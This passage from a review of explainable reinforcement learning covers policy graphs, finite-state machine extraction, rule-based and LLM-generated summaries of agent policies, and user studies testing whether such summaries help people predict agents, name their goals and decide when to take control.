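McCalmon and colleagues also showed people CAPS graphs of different sizes, all with labels. The size chosen by their formula gave the best combination of comprehension and low action entropy, which suggests that the grouping matters to some extent. To separate the effect of the grouping from that of the labels, a study would have to remove the labels from a CAPS graph or add labels to one of Topin and Veloso's graphs.

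People could see the graph while they answered, so the study tested whether they could look up an action in it, not whether they had learned anything about the agent that they could use without it.

Liu and colleagues later labeled each node with the number of steps the agent is expected to need to finish the task and its probability of failing. The failure probability is an average over the node's states, so it can hide a dangerous state. If one of 50 states leads to certain failure and the others are safe, the node shows 2%. Students explored these graphs and could ask up to three questions about what would happen if the agent acted differently.

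According to the paper's abstract, 68.2% of people became more confident that they understood the agent. Its tables give lower figures, 47.7% (21 of 44) for Mountain Car and 29.4% (15 of 51) for a grid world. In the grid world, 31 people started at the highest confidence level, so their ratings could not rise. The study had no comparison group, so seeing the task for longer might have had the same effect.

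### Graphs from inside the network

Another approach groups states by how the agent's own neural network represents them. Zahavy, Ben-Zrihem and Mannor (2016) did this in *Graying the black box* for agents that played three Atari games. Theirs is the older clustering method in the comparisons above. They recorded the activity of the network's neurons during play and used t-SNE, a technique that arranges complex data on a flat map so that similar items lie close together. States that the network represents similarly therefore form clusters. They used these maps to describe the agents' strategies, but a person had to decide where each cluster began and ended and what its states had in common.

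*Visualizing Dynamics* (Ben Zrihem, Zahavy and Mannor, 2016) automates the grouping and draws a directed graph on top of the map. A related paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Discovers Internal Models* (2016), clusters states by their two map coordinates and estimated value. The clusters need no hand-written features, but someone still has to look at the game screens in each cluster to find out what it means.

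Some agents also have a memory, so their actions can depend on what they saw earlier. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) turned such agents into *Moore machines*, which have a finite number of memory states, each with a fixed action. Each new observation determines which state comes next.

A recurrent network's memory is a list of continuous numbers, so it can have a practically endless number of values. Koul and colleagues trained a second network to compress this list into units that can only be −1, 0 or 1, and then to reconstruct the original from them. They trained a third to do the same for observations. They inserted both into the agent, trained it further where necessary to match its original action probabilities, and recorded every combination of units that came up during play. Finally, they merged equivalent memory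 states with a standard algorithm.

Of the four machines built for each game, the table shows the one with the highest score, or the smallest of those that tied for the highest score.

| Game | Agent's score | Machine's score | Memory states before merging | Memory states after merging | Distinct observations after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373 | 3 | 10 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
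| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26 | 24 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 100 | 1,173 | 13 | 79 |
| Breakout | 773 | 423 | 1,898 | 8 | 30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,430 | 1,931 | 6 | 27 |

In Pong, the agent's action depends only on the current observation, so it doesn't need its memory. In Bowling and Freeway, the machine treats every screen as the same observation, so the agent ignores the screen. The Freeway agent always moves up. The Bowling agent takes a fixed series of actions and then repeats a loop, which Koul and colleagues say is not obvious from watching it play. They used versions of the games without randomness, and an agent like this would probably do badly if the game varied.

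The Breakout machine shows how much a rare error can matter. After clearing the first board, the player must press the fire button to continue the game. The original agent pressed it, but the machine did not, so it waited until time ran out and scored little more than half as many points. This mistake would hardly lower a fidelity score, because pressing the button takes only a moment in a long game.

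These machines are small enough to draw, but their observations are only combinations of −1, 0 and 1, and Koul and colleagues did not work out what they meant in any of the Atari games. A person could learn from the graph that the Pong agent distinguishes ten kinds of screen, but not what those kinds are.

### Building nodes from predicates

CAPS finds clusters and then describes them, while other methods define the nodes by predicates from the start. Saulières describes a 2024 version by Domenech i Vila and colleagues in which all states where the same predicates hold share a node, and each edge shows an action and a probability.

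For Pac-Man, the predicates might be "a ghost is near", "the ghosts are edible" and "a power pellet is near". Every node then has an exact description that is true of all its states. But the graph can't show any distinction that the predicates leave out. If Pac-Man behaves differently in dead ends and no predicate covers them, the node will show a mixture of actions without any explanation. Adding predicates helps, but each one can double the number of nodes, so ten predicates allow up to 1,024.

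*Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) adds information about where the agent is likely to end up. The user names an outcome, called a desire, such as eating a ghost. The algorithm then works backwards through the graph to compute the probability that the agent will eventually bring about this outcome from each node. Suppose this probability is 0.75 at node B, and the agent moves from node A to B with probability 0.8. If A's other transitions never lead to eating a ghost, the probability at A is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6.

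The user also sets a commitment threshold, the lowest probability of an outcome at which the method attributes an intention to the agent. At node A, Pac-Man has a 60% chance of eating a ghost, so the method attributes that intention to him with a threshold of 0.5 but not with one of 0.9. A lower threshold therefore explains more of the agent's behaviour, but less reliably. The probabilities depend on the Markov assumption, so they can be wrong if a node combines states with different futures.

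Including relevant history in the definition of a node can reduce such errors. *GraphACM* (2026) does this for agents based on large language models, merging several runs of an agent on the same task into one graph. Two moments belong to the same node only if the current environment and the relevant information from earlier steps match. For example, an agent that returns to a web page after finding a password elsewhere would be in a different node from an agent that still lacks the password. The graph shows where the runs diverge and which actions the agent took in equivalent situations.

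### Summarising several agents together

When several agents work together, a separate graph for each one does not show how they cooperate. Suppose two robots must lift a beam together. Each robot's graph may show that it often lifts beams, but neither graph shows whether the robots lift at the same time.

*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) summarises policies for agents that act on their own observations without a shared clock. It represents each run as a Hasse diagram, a graph that shows which tasks come before which others. Each node lists a task and the agents that completed it.

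Suppose robot 1 puts out a fire and then lifts the beam, while robot 2 treats a victim and then helps with the beam. The algorithm adds one robot's tasks at a time. Because lifting the beam appears in both sequences, it becomes a single node labeled with both robots' names. Arrows lead to it from the fire and from the victim, but no arrow connects those two because neither robot's record shows which came first. Finally, the algorithm removes any arrow between two tasks that a longer path already connects in the same order. Boggess and colleagues proved that the resulting graph includes all of each agent's tasks and preserves their order.

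In a search-and-rescue problem with nine agents and seven tasks, these diagrams had an average of eight nodes, while separate policy graphs shown side by side had 534 in total. However, each diagram covers one run, whereas the separate graphs cover 100. Each of the 100 runs produced a different diagram, so showing them all would take about 800 nodes. The method makes a single run much easier to read, but someone still has to choose which runs to show.

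In a user study, 20 people used each method to answer six questions, such as which robots were most likely to complete a task or whether one task always had to come before another. They got 4.25 right on average with the new summaries and 3.1 with the separate graphs, a statistically significant difference. They rated the new summaries slightly higher for completeness, but their ratings for understanding, satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly.

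As in the CAPS study, the display may account for part of the improvement. Participants saw the three most common plans as tables of which robot did what, with written rules about task order, rather than the Hasse diagrams themselves. Such a rule can directly answer a question about order, whereas people with separate graphs had to compare them to find the answer.

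## Describing a policy in words

A policy graph shows how situations follow one another, but someone who only wants to know when a robot turns left has to search the graph for the answer. *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) presents a system that answers such questions in a sentence. It works for controllers with hand-written rules and for reinforcement learning agents, with or without neural networks. Hayes and Shah intended it to help non-experts find out what is wrong with a robot.

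### From a question to a sentence

The method describes states by predicates, like those that label the nodes of some policy graphs. Suppose someone asks Pac-Man, "When do you turn left?", and three predicates describe each junction where he can go left or right:

| Ghost on the right | Ghosts edible | Power pellet on the left | Pac-Man turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | Left |
| Yes | No | Yes | Left |
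| No | No | Yes | Left |
| No | No | No | Right |
| Any | Yes | Any | Right |

The system produces its answer in three steps:

1. It selects the combinations in which Pac-Man turns left, which are the first three rows.
2. It shortens them by Boolean minimization. The first two rows differ only in the power pellet, so the pellet makes no difference there, and they merge into "ghost on the right, ghosts not edible". The second and third rows merge in the same way into "power pellet on the left, ghosts not edible". The Quine-McCluskey algorithm does this for any number of predicates and keeps as few merged conditions as it can while still covering every left turn.
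3. It puts the result into a sentence template: "I turn left when there is a ghost on the right and the ghosts are not edible, or when there is a power pellet on the left and the ghosts are not edible."

Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022), in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use the same algorithm to answer "why not" questions. For these questions, the algorithm looks for the shortest condition that is true in the state the person asks about but false in every state where the agent takes the action. If someone asks why Pac-Man doesn't turn left in the fourth row, the answer is that there is no ghost on the right and no power pellet on the left.

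### Long answers and vague ones

The answer is short only if the agent mostly takes the same action in combinations that differ in one predicate. Suppose Pac-Man turned left whenever an odd number of the three predicates was true. No two of the four combinations where he turns left differ in just one predicate, so none can be merged, and the answer has four conditions with three parts each. With ten predicates, the same pattern needs 512 conditions.

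Answers, like the nodes of a policy graph, become vague when the predicates omit something that affects the agent's choice. In the version that Boggess and colleagues adapted, a state counts as a match if the agent has any chance of taking the action there, so a state where the agent turns left 1% of the time counts as much as one where it always turns left.

Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, point out that Hayes and Shah's method gives an answer with no condition if an action occurs in every combination. Its answers for two different actions can also include the same condition. For example, a person who reads that Pac-Man turns left when a ghost is near, and also turns right when a ghost is near, cannot predict his next move.

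Answers get even longer with several agents. In an example from Boggess and colleagues, three robots have six predicates each, and a drone needs a ground robot's help to rescue a victim. When the researchers applied the original method directly, its answer about the rescue included an irrelevant fire and obstacle but not the need for a ground robot. They therefore used knowledge of the task to keep only each robot's two predicates about the victim. This reduces the number of true-or-false values from 18 to six and the worst-case limit on computing time by a factor of about 330,000.

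In their 2026 work on agents without a shared clock, Boggess and colleagues also express uncertainty in the answer. If the records don't show whether task B came before or after task C, they state that B "may" need to be completed first. For a foraging task with nine agents, this produced 13 certain and 11 possible conditions, compared with 104 when they merged separate answers for each agent. For a warehouse task, it produced 153 conditions, all only possible, an answer that accurately reflects the records but is unusable.

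In a test on smaller examples, 21 people made significantly more correct predictions with the new answers than with the merged ones for all three types of question ("when", "why not" and "what"). The merged answers were a weak baseline because they often left out how one robot's task depends on another's.

Terra and colleagues shorten answers by dropping rare cases. Their method groups similar states into clusters and keeps the most common combinations of predicate values in each until they cover a chosen share of the cluster. The answer then mentions only the predicates whose values are the same in every combination kept. Suppose a cluster has 100 states in which Pac-Man turned left, the share is 80%, and four combinations account for 60, 25, 10 and 5 states. The method keeps the first two. If a ghost is on the right in both, but the ghosts are edible in only one, the answer mentions only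 the ghost on the right. It ignores the other 15 states, even if turning left in some of them got Pac-Man killed.

Terra and colleagues use a language model only to translate the user's question into a database query. They also tried three language models for turning the selected data into text, but the models left out some information and made mistakes in presenting the rest. The final system therefore uses fixed templates.

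### How SySLLM writes a summary

Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025), in *SySLLM*, give the language model the larger job of finding the patterns as well as describing them. Nobody has to ask a question. The result is a short text about the agent's goals, how it explores and how it makes decisions. *From Actions to Words* presents an extended version of the method, which works as follows:

1. The agent plays a number of episodes, usually 50.
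2. Hand-written rules turn each observation and action into text. For example, an observation might become a statement that the agent is facing a locked door with a key to its left. The record also includes the reward and the episode number.
3. A prompt combines general instructions, a description of the task, the text records and instructions for a concise summary.
4. If the records are too long for the language model, it summarizes them in parts and then summarizes those summaries.
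5. The language model writes several candidate summaries, ten in the 2025 version. A second model converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the system ranks the candidates by their distance from the average. It picks the one in the middle of the ranking, because the closest ones tend to be too general and the furthest ones too specific.

No step compares the finished text with the records. The last step removes unusual candidates, but a false claim that appears in most candidates will probably remain. When the system summarizes in parts, the final summary also cannot recover anything the first round left out.

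Admoni and colleagues first tested the method on seven agents in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds. Three of the agents had to find a key and unlock a door. One saw a 7 × 7 area and succeeded in 93% of episodes, another saw only a 3 × 3 area and succeeded in 77%, and the third acted at random and never succeeded. The other four agents avoided moving obstacles, got past lava, opened two doors in order or found a way through walls. *From Actions to Words* adds two agents in Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft. One collected resources and the other acted at random. The language model was GPT-4 Turbo.

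The summaries of the three door-unlocking agents differed in sensible ways. According to its summary, the first agent turned towards the nearest key or door and usually finished in 15 to 25 steps. Its measured average was 20.25 steps. The short-sighted agent's summary described it as moving forward until it met an obstacle and then turning. The random agent's summary described unstructured behaviour, such as picking up keys and dropping them again. The task description was the same for all three agents, so the language model was doing more than restating it.

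Average performance figures can support only some of these claims. *From Actions to Words* lists a 100% success rate beside the claim that the lava agent consistently jumps the gap. That rate shows that the agent reached its goal but not how, and MiniGrid agents have no jump action.

### Comparison with summaries by experts

To check the content more closely, six graduate students with experience in reinforcement learning watched two minutes of video of each agent assigned to them and wrote their own summaries, following the same guidelines as the language model. The researchers split all the summaries into individual claims and compared them by hand. A full match counted as 1 and a partial match as 0.5.

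*Recall* is the share of an expert's claims that also appear in the generated summary, with a partial match counting as half. If an expert made four claims and the summary matched two fully and one partly, recall would be 2.5 / 4 = 0.625. *Precision* is the share of the generated claims that the experts accepted, with partly accepted claims also counting as half.

| Agent | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
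| Door, wide view | 0.687 | 0.864 |
| Door, short-sighted | 0.878 | 0.839 |
| Moving obstacles | 0.739 | 0.769 |
| Lava | 0.794 | 0.811 |
| Two doors | 0.871 | 0.834 |
| Walls | 0.914 | 0.795 |
| Crafter, resource collector | 0.931 | 0.871 |
| Crafter, random | 0.902 | 0.929 |
| Average | 0.840 | 0.839 |

*From Actions to Words* describes both measures as consistently above 0.8, which is true of the averages but not of every agent. It also takes the precision of 0.839 as a sign that the language model invented, or hallucinated, very little. But that figure could mean that experts rejected about one claim in six, found about one in three only partly right, or something in between. All the experts rejected the claim that the agent in the wall task frequently checks for walls in its path and in adjacent squares. The language model may have made this up because the text records listed the visible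 walls at each step, whether or not they affected the agent's choice.

Experts also disagreed about what was worth mentioning. For the first door-unlocking agent, the summary covered half of one expert's claims and 92% of another's. Low recall can therefore reflect what an expert chose to mention as much as a gap in the summary.

The experts' judgement is also a limited standard of truth, because nobody can check from two minutes of video how often an agent does something over many episodes. The summary of the random Crafter agent included a claim that it often did nothing. This agent picked uniformly from all its actions, so doing nothing should have been no more common than any other action. Yet this summary received the highest precision of all. Counting the actions in the records would have been a better test.

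### Text compared with HIGHLIGHTS videos

The user study compared generated text with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos of the three door-unlocking agents. The researchers recruited 200 people online and kept the answers of 192. In the first task, participants watched two minutes of an agent's play and then rated a text summary and a highlights video of the same agent. The text scored higher on all eight measures of quality, and 75.5% of participants preferred it. The average preference was 5.97 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant no preference and higher scores favoured the text.

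In the second task, each person saw either text or highlights and had to match each summary to one of three short videos of different agents. Both groups did better than guessing, and their accuracy did not differ significantly for any of the three agents. For the short-sighted agent, people who read text were significantly more confident (p = 0.0008).

This is good evidence that people like text, and some evidence that text conveys enough for them to tell three very different agents apart. One of the three acted at random, which is easy to recognise in any format. Participants did not have to predict an agent's moves in new situations.

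Participants valued the text partly because it seemed to explain the agent's reasons. One wrote that the agent in the video sometimes seemed to turn random corners and that the summary explained why. But the language model was given only a description of the task and descriptions of what the agent saw, what it did and the rewards it received, so any reason it gave was an inference from these.

### When a language model assumes the wrong goal

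In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested how such inferences go wrong. They explained single actions, not whole policies. Their agents followed hand-written rules, so the researchers knew the true reason for every move. In a search-and-rescue task, a "Rescue" agent removed rubble as soon as it found any, while a "Search" agent explored every room first. Zhang and colleagues picked moments when both agents would make the same move but then act differently, and asked GPT-4 to explain the move.

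GPT-4 received one of three kinds of information. The first was only the task description and the current situation and move. The second added examples of the agent's earlier states and actions. The third added the rules behind the move, taken from a decision tree trained to imitate the agent. The table shows how many of the 20 explanations for each agent identified the right strategy.

| Information about the agent's behaviour | Rescue agent | Search agent |
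|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 0% |
| Examples of states and actions | 60% | 0% |
| Rules from the decision tree | 90% | 90% |

Without the rules, GPT-4 explained the moves as if every agent were trying to rescue victims as fast as possible. For the Rescue agent this was often correct, even when GPT-4 had no information about the agent's earlier behaviour. An accurate explanation therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 learned anything from the records, because it may have guessed the obvious goal.

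This also weakens the expert comparison for SySLLM. Its agents either pursued the intended goal or acted at random, and none competently pursued a different one. Developers most need an accurate summary when an agent has learned the wrong goal, which is also when the task description is most likely to mislead the language model. A useful control would be to generate summaries from the task description alone and count how many of their claims the experts accept.

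GPT-4's explanations also contained far fewer invented facts when it had the decision-tree rules. With examples of states and actions, they sometimes contained more than with no information about behaviour, apparently because the explanations were more cautious when GPT-4 had less information. *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (2023), an earlier report on this approach, found the same pattern in 30 explanations, although its language model could process only five examples at a time. Much stronger models that can process far longer records have since replaced GPT-4 and would probably make fewer such mistakes. But neither records nor demonstrations can distinguish between goals that lead to the same behaviour.

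Zhang and colleagues then asked 29 people to predict an agent's next move before and after reading an explanation. The odds of a correct prediction were about four times as high with explanations based on the decision tree as with no explanation, and 14 times as high as with explanations based on examples. These ratios suggest that people predicted less accurately with explanations based on examples than with none, although the researchers had not set out to test this.

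People nevertheless did not significantly prefer the better explanations to the ones based on examples. In interviews, some admitted that an explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but liked it anyway because it might have been true of some other agent. Participants' reports of false statements were also not significantly related to where the false statements were. So the fact that 75.5% preferred SySLLM's text does not show that the text is accurate.

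### What text and video each lose

Suppose the power pellets were in the corners of the maze in all 50 recorded games, and Pac-Man went to a corner early in 45 of them. A text summary might describe him as seeking power pellets so that he can eat ghosts. That would spare the reader from watching many games to spot the pattern. But the records would fit equally well with an agent that just heads for corners, and the reader couldn't tell this from the summary.

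A highlights video would show Pac-Man arriving at a corner and eating the pellet, with no claim about his goal. Viewers would probably draw the same conclusion as the language model. People also read too much into clips, as they did with the Frogger expert that seemed indecisive. But a viewer can rewatch the clip and look for another explanation, while a reader of a written summary sees only the writer's conclusion.

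Video doesn't show well how often something happens. Five clips of Pac-Man in corners don't show whether he goes there in 45 games out of 50 or in five. A text can give the number, but SySLLM's summaries mostly use words such as "consistently" and "occasionally". Text also leaves out timing and position. According to one summary, the agent in the obstacle task sometimes makes unnecessary turns when obstacles are close together. A person would need to see one of those turns to decide whether this matters. *From Actions to Words* proposes combining text and video in future work. For example, each claim could come with the number of episodes that support it, a clip that illustrates it and, if there is one, a clip that contradicts it.

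### Testing a description by following it

Readers cannot reliably spot false claims, so the claims need a separate check. Terra and colleagues check template sentences by turning each one back into a rule and comparing the rule's actions with the agent's. Suppose "a ghost is near" appears in the answers for both left and right, and Pac-Man turned left in 30 of the 40 recorded cases. A rule that always predicts the more common action, left, matches the agent in 75% of cases.

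They also count how many conditions appear under more than one action and how many recorded states no condition covers. Finally, they use the rules to control the agent's task directly. Across three public environments and a telecommunications task, the rules performed satisfactorily in some cases.

However, the rules use counts of how often each action followed a condition, and when no condition fits, they fall back on the nearest one. A reader who has only the sentences has neither the counts nor this fallback, so the rules' fidelity may overstate how well a person could predict the agent.

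Free text is harder to convert, because a phrase such as "survival-oriented strategy" does not specify an action for any state. More concrete claims are easy to test. To check whether an agent turns towards the nearest key or door, a program could find every recorded step at which a key or door was visible and count how often the agent turned towards the nearest one. Claims about purpose could not be converted this way, but the reader would at least learn which parts of the summary are interpretation.

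## Whether summaries help people predict agents and foresee failures

A summary can match an agent's behaviour closely without helping people predict what the agent will do. Only tests with people can show whether it helps. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) report in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* that only 16 of the 74 papers in a survey of explainable reinforcement learning (XRL) included a user study. The existing studies also set people very different tasks, and success at one is weak evidence of success at another.

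### What studies ask people to do

In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue that researchers should judge an explanation by what people can do with it, as well as by how they rate it. They describe four main tests for people who want to find faults in an agent. The table applies these tests to Pac-Man.

| Test | Question | Difficulty |
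|---|---|---|
| Next action | Which way will he turn here? | People can often guess, and one move reveals little about a game of hundreds |
| Goal | Is he after pellets, after ghosts or trying to stay alive? | Researchers have to train a separate agent for each goal |
| Sub-goal | What is he trying to do in the next few moves? | Sub-goals have no agreed definition, so researchers may have to label them by hand |
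| Changed situation | What would have to be different for him to turn left? | Finding the smallest such change takes a lot of computation |

For agents that work alongside people, Gyevnar and Towers suggest measuring how well the team performs and how often its members get in each other's way. They also recommend timing people's answers, although these times are noisy.

Each test limits what the explanation may contain. For example, if people have to name the agent's goal, the explanation cannot state it. A SySLLM summary would be hard to use in such a test because it describes the agent's goals, and people could repeat the language model's guess.

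The list leaves out foreseeing failures and choosing the better of two agents, which is a common test of policy summaries. The following table shows what participants had to do in the studies described so far.

| What people saw | What they had to do |
|---|---|
| Clips of important states | Choose the better agent; identify what matters to it |
| Clips of common, rare or difficult moments | Judge how far an agent can get and where it needs practice |
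| Clips with saliency maps | Identify what matters to an agent; choose the better one |
| Comparisons of two agents | Choose the better agent or version; compare their traits |
| Teaching demonstrations | Predict actions or paths in new situations |
| Reward bars | Predict the next action; say which reward an agent prioritises |
| Policy graphs | Find the current node and predict the next action, with the graph in view |
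| Text summaries | Match a summary to a video; rate its quality |

The evidence that summaries help is strongest for choosing between agents. In studies of 40 to 280 people, several teams have found that well-chosen clips improve these choices. But the comparisons often favored the new method. DISAGREEMENTS, for example, showed people twice as many clips of each agent as the method it beat. Gyevnar and Towers recommend always including a group that gets no explanation, to measure how well people can guess without one. In Anderson and colleagues' study of reward bars, such a group predicted some decisions well.

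A prediction test can also measure how well people read a summary instead of how well they predict the agent. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) trained decision trees to imitate agents, then showed 50 people a tree for Ms. Pac-Man and asked which action the tree would choose in various situations. A correct answer shows that someone can read the tree, but it predicts the agent's action only where the tree and the agent agree. In LunarLander, one tree agreed with its agent in 78% of states but earned less than half of the agent's reward, so a person who read that tree perfectly could still be badly wrong about how the agent lands.

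### Critical states and taking control

Huang and colleagues, who proposed showing people a robot's critical states, tested whether this helps them decide when to take control. Suppose someone has seen a self-driving car's critical states, approved of its actions in them and is now supervising it. Huang and colleagues distinguish three cases:

- The current situation does not seem critical to the person, who can leave the car alone.
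- The situation seems critical and resembles one of the car's critical states. The person has already seen the car act correctly there and can leave it alone.
- The situation seems critical, but the car does not treat it as critical. The person should take over immediately.

The third case requires the person to notice an omission.

In Huang and colleagues' first experiment, 72 people recruited online judged an agent playing Pong. The researchers chose the critical states by hand so that each set had at most one fault. Some people saw a correct set. Others saw a set that lacked an important state, included a harmless one or showed the agent making a wrong move. A comparison group saw no states and learned only that the agent won 95% of its games. Everyone then looked at six situations, two of them critical, and said whether they would take control in each.

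After seeing the wrong move, people trusted the player less, were less willing to use it and thought it needed more help (p < 0.0001 for each). They were also more likely to take control in two of the six situations. A missing state did not significantly lower any of these ratings, even though Pong is so simple that the correct set had few states to remember. People who saw a set with a missing or harmless state took control somewhat more often in the critical situations, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.11).

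The groups had only about 12 people each, so the study had a good chance of detecting a change in a yes-or-no answer only if the change was very large, for instance from 25% to 80%. People may therefore notice omissions more often than this result suggests, but a designer can't rely on them to do so.

Nearly half of the people who had seen the player make the right move in a similar state still chose to take control.

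In the second experiment, Huang and colleagues trained one simulated highway car for 10,000 iterations and another for 3,000. Their crash rates were similar, at one per 700 steps and one per 640, partly because the cars could only steer and some crashes were unavoidable. But the less trained car failed in a few simple traffic situations that the other could handle. Two of its ten critical states were false alarms, in which the choice of action did not really matter.

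Sixty people, again recruited online, judged both cars. One group saw each car's ten critical states, another watched a minute of continuous driving, and a third saw randomly selected states. All participants rated their trust in each car and then how likely they would be to take control in nine situations. Seven of these were critical, including at least two that the less trained car could not handle.

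People who had seen the critical states were significantly more inclined to take control of the worse car than of the better one (p = 0.001). The other two groups showed no such difference. Trust ratings followed the same pattern, but not significantly. The critical-states group agreed significantly more with the better car's set of critical states (p = 0.01).

This is the best evidence that a policy summary can help people supervise an agent, and the comparison with random states makes it more convincing. However, because the analysis combined all seven critical situations, it shows that people were warier of the worse car, but not that they took over in the situations it couldn't handle.

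Across those seven situations, people who had seen critical states were also less inclined to take control of either car than people in the other two groups. That may be appropriate for the better car, but with the worse one it could mean leaving the car in control just before it fails. A summary can therefore help people judge which car is better and still make them trust both too much.

Huang and colleagues also suspect that an agent that performs well in training but has implausible critical states will fail in some situations outside its training. They did not test this.

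### Naming the agent's goal

Towers and colleagues tested whether people can tell what an agent is trying to achieve. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different reward function:

- One point for every pellet eaten.
- One point for every power pellet or ghost eaten.
- Half a point for every step survived.
- Minus half a point for every step survived, so that the agent tries to die quickly.

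One hundred people recruited online each saw four kinds of explanation. A *video* showed what the agent did after a similar moment in its training. A *reward forecast* used text and a graph to show the agent's expected rewards over the next 40 steps. An *action description* stated the agent's next move in words, and a *saliency map* was made for the same move with SARFA. Participants answered four questions with each kind of explanation, choosing one of the four goals and rating their confidence, which gave 400 answers per kind. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

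| Explanation | Correct | Answers given with confidence | Correct among those | Self-rated understanding, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Action description | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

The two middle columns combine the answers "confident" and "very confident".

People did better than guessing on all four goals only when they saw the video. With reward forecasts, most of the improvement came from the agent that tried to die. It was the only one with negative rewards, so people could recognise it from a minus sign. With action descriptions, people did well only on the agent that tried to survive, which they identified 46.5% of the time. But they also chose survival about a third of the time for the other agents, so part of this success came from favouring that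 answer. With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal.

The video is also the only one of the four that partly resembles a policy summary, because it shows a stretch of behaviour. However, the method picks the clip for its similarity to the current situation rather than for how well it conveys the whole policy. The study therefore supports showing people behaviour over time, but doesn't test any method of selecting clips for a summary. Several clips might have worked better than one. Saliency maps and action descriptions explain single moves, so a question about long-term goals put them at a disadvantage.

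The study had no group without explanations, but Gyevnar and Towers suggest that a plain description of the next action can sometimes serve as the baseline instead. Compared with that description, the video added about 24 percentage points and the saliency map added nothing.

Even with the video, people often failed to recognize when the agent was trying to die, the goal a developer would most need to detect. They identified this goal correctly in 45 of 100 answers. In another 49, they thought the agent was trying either to survive or to eat power pellets and ghosts.

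The survey itself may have caused some errors. Several participants found the instructions or explanations confusing, and Towers and colleagues did not check whether participants were still paying attention later on. The agents also made some poor moves, which could have obscured their goals. But such confusion should also have lowered participants' confidence, and many remained confident.

### Confidence and accuracy

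With action descriptions, people were confident in 55% of their answers, but only 28% of those answers were correct. They rated their understanding almost as highly as with the video, even though the video led to nearly twice as many correct answers. Judged only by these ratings, the two explanations would have seemed to work about equally well.

Confidence was a somewhat better guide to accuracy within a single method. With the video, accuracy rose from 31% when people were unconfident to 60% when they were very confident, but with action descriptions it fell from 29% to 21%.

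*ACTER* (2024) tested explanations that show how a different sequence of actions would have prevented a failure. Sixty people saw examples of highway crashes with explanations, then had to work out how to prevent other crashes without the help of explanations. Those shown ACTER's explanations did no better than those shown explanations that suggested no actions, but they were significantly more confident that they understood the agent (p = 0.0342). Raising confidence without improving judgement is worse than having no effect, because it could stop people from checking further.

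HIGHLIGHTS helped people choose between Pac-Man agents without making them more confident. But in Boggess and colleagues' study of explanations for several agents, the new answers both led to more correct predictions and received higher ratings on every measure of quality.

Towers and colleagues claim that two earlier studies, Septon and colleagues' study of reward bars and *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), show the same combination of poor performance and high confidence. *GANterfactual-RL* used states chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV to show people how a game screen would have to change for an agent to act differently. The claim is too sweeping for Septon and colleagues' study, in which reward bars significantly improved people's answers.

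People can also find a system effective while misusing it. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), participants wrote queries to find specific behaviour, such as moments when a car is behind another one. They rated the system as highly effective and found it easier to use over time. But some confused "behind" with "in front of", and others ignored the conditions they were supposed to place on the agent's path. Someone who confuses the two positions will get clips of the wrong situation and may draw confident conclusions from them.

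Gyevnar and Towers still want researchers to ask people's opinions, because these may indicate which explanations people will adopt. The most useful question is whether people's confidence matches their accuracy. They warn that someone with a strong but false belief about an agent may do worse than someone given no explanation.

### Foreseeing failures that the summary does not show

Very few studies test whether people can foresee a failure in a situation they have not seen. Most work on failures examines ones that have already happened. Examples include *ACTER* and *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), a 70-person study of which features of a situation caused an agent's mistake.

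*Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) comes closer. Its participants act as non-expert inspectors who must decide before deployment which of two Space Invaders agents is flawed. But they already know that one agent is flawed, which a real inspector would not know.

In their Frogger study, Sequeira and Gervasio asked people where each agent needed practice. The table shows how far the answers differed from the distribution of the agent's deaths across the game's regions, where 0 is a perfect match.

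| Summary | Best agent | Overcautious agent |
|---|---|---|
| Infrequent states | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Minima | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Half minima, half maxima | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| Half frequent, half infrequent | 0.01 | 0.04 |

A summary that showed exactly where one agent failed was badly misleading about where the other failed. A summary mixing frequent and infrequent states worked for both agents, but nobody could have known this in advance. The measure also left out lives lost by running out of moves, which accounted for 70% of the overcautious agent's losses, so people could get an excellent score without noticing that agent's main problem.

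Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, ran the most direct test. Their agent had learned to reach a goal in a small grid world with four connected rooms. It always started in the same room during training and usually failed when it started in another. Participants watched ten videos and then answered ten questions. There were three kinds of video:

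- Randomly selected runs from the usual starting room.
- Runs from the same room that contained the agent's most critical states, measured by entropy.
- Runs in which a separate program first steered the agent to a random place, so that people saw what it did from there.

In one task, people saw the agent start in a room where it had not started during training, and chose which of three continuations it actually followed. One wrong option showed the agent succeeding, and the other showed it failing in a different way. In another task, they predicted whether an agent would succeed from various starting positions across all four rooms.

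| Videos | Correct continuation | People | Correct prediction of success or failure | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random runs | 4% | 10 | 63% | 19 |
| Critical states | 15% | 10 | 64% | 17 |
| Runs from varied places | 36% | 10 | 69% | 21 |

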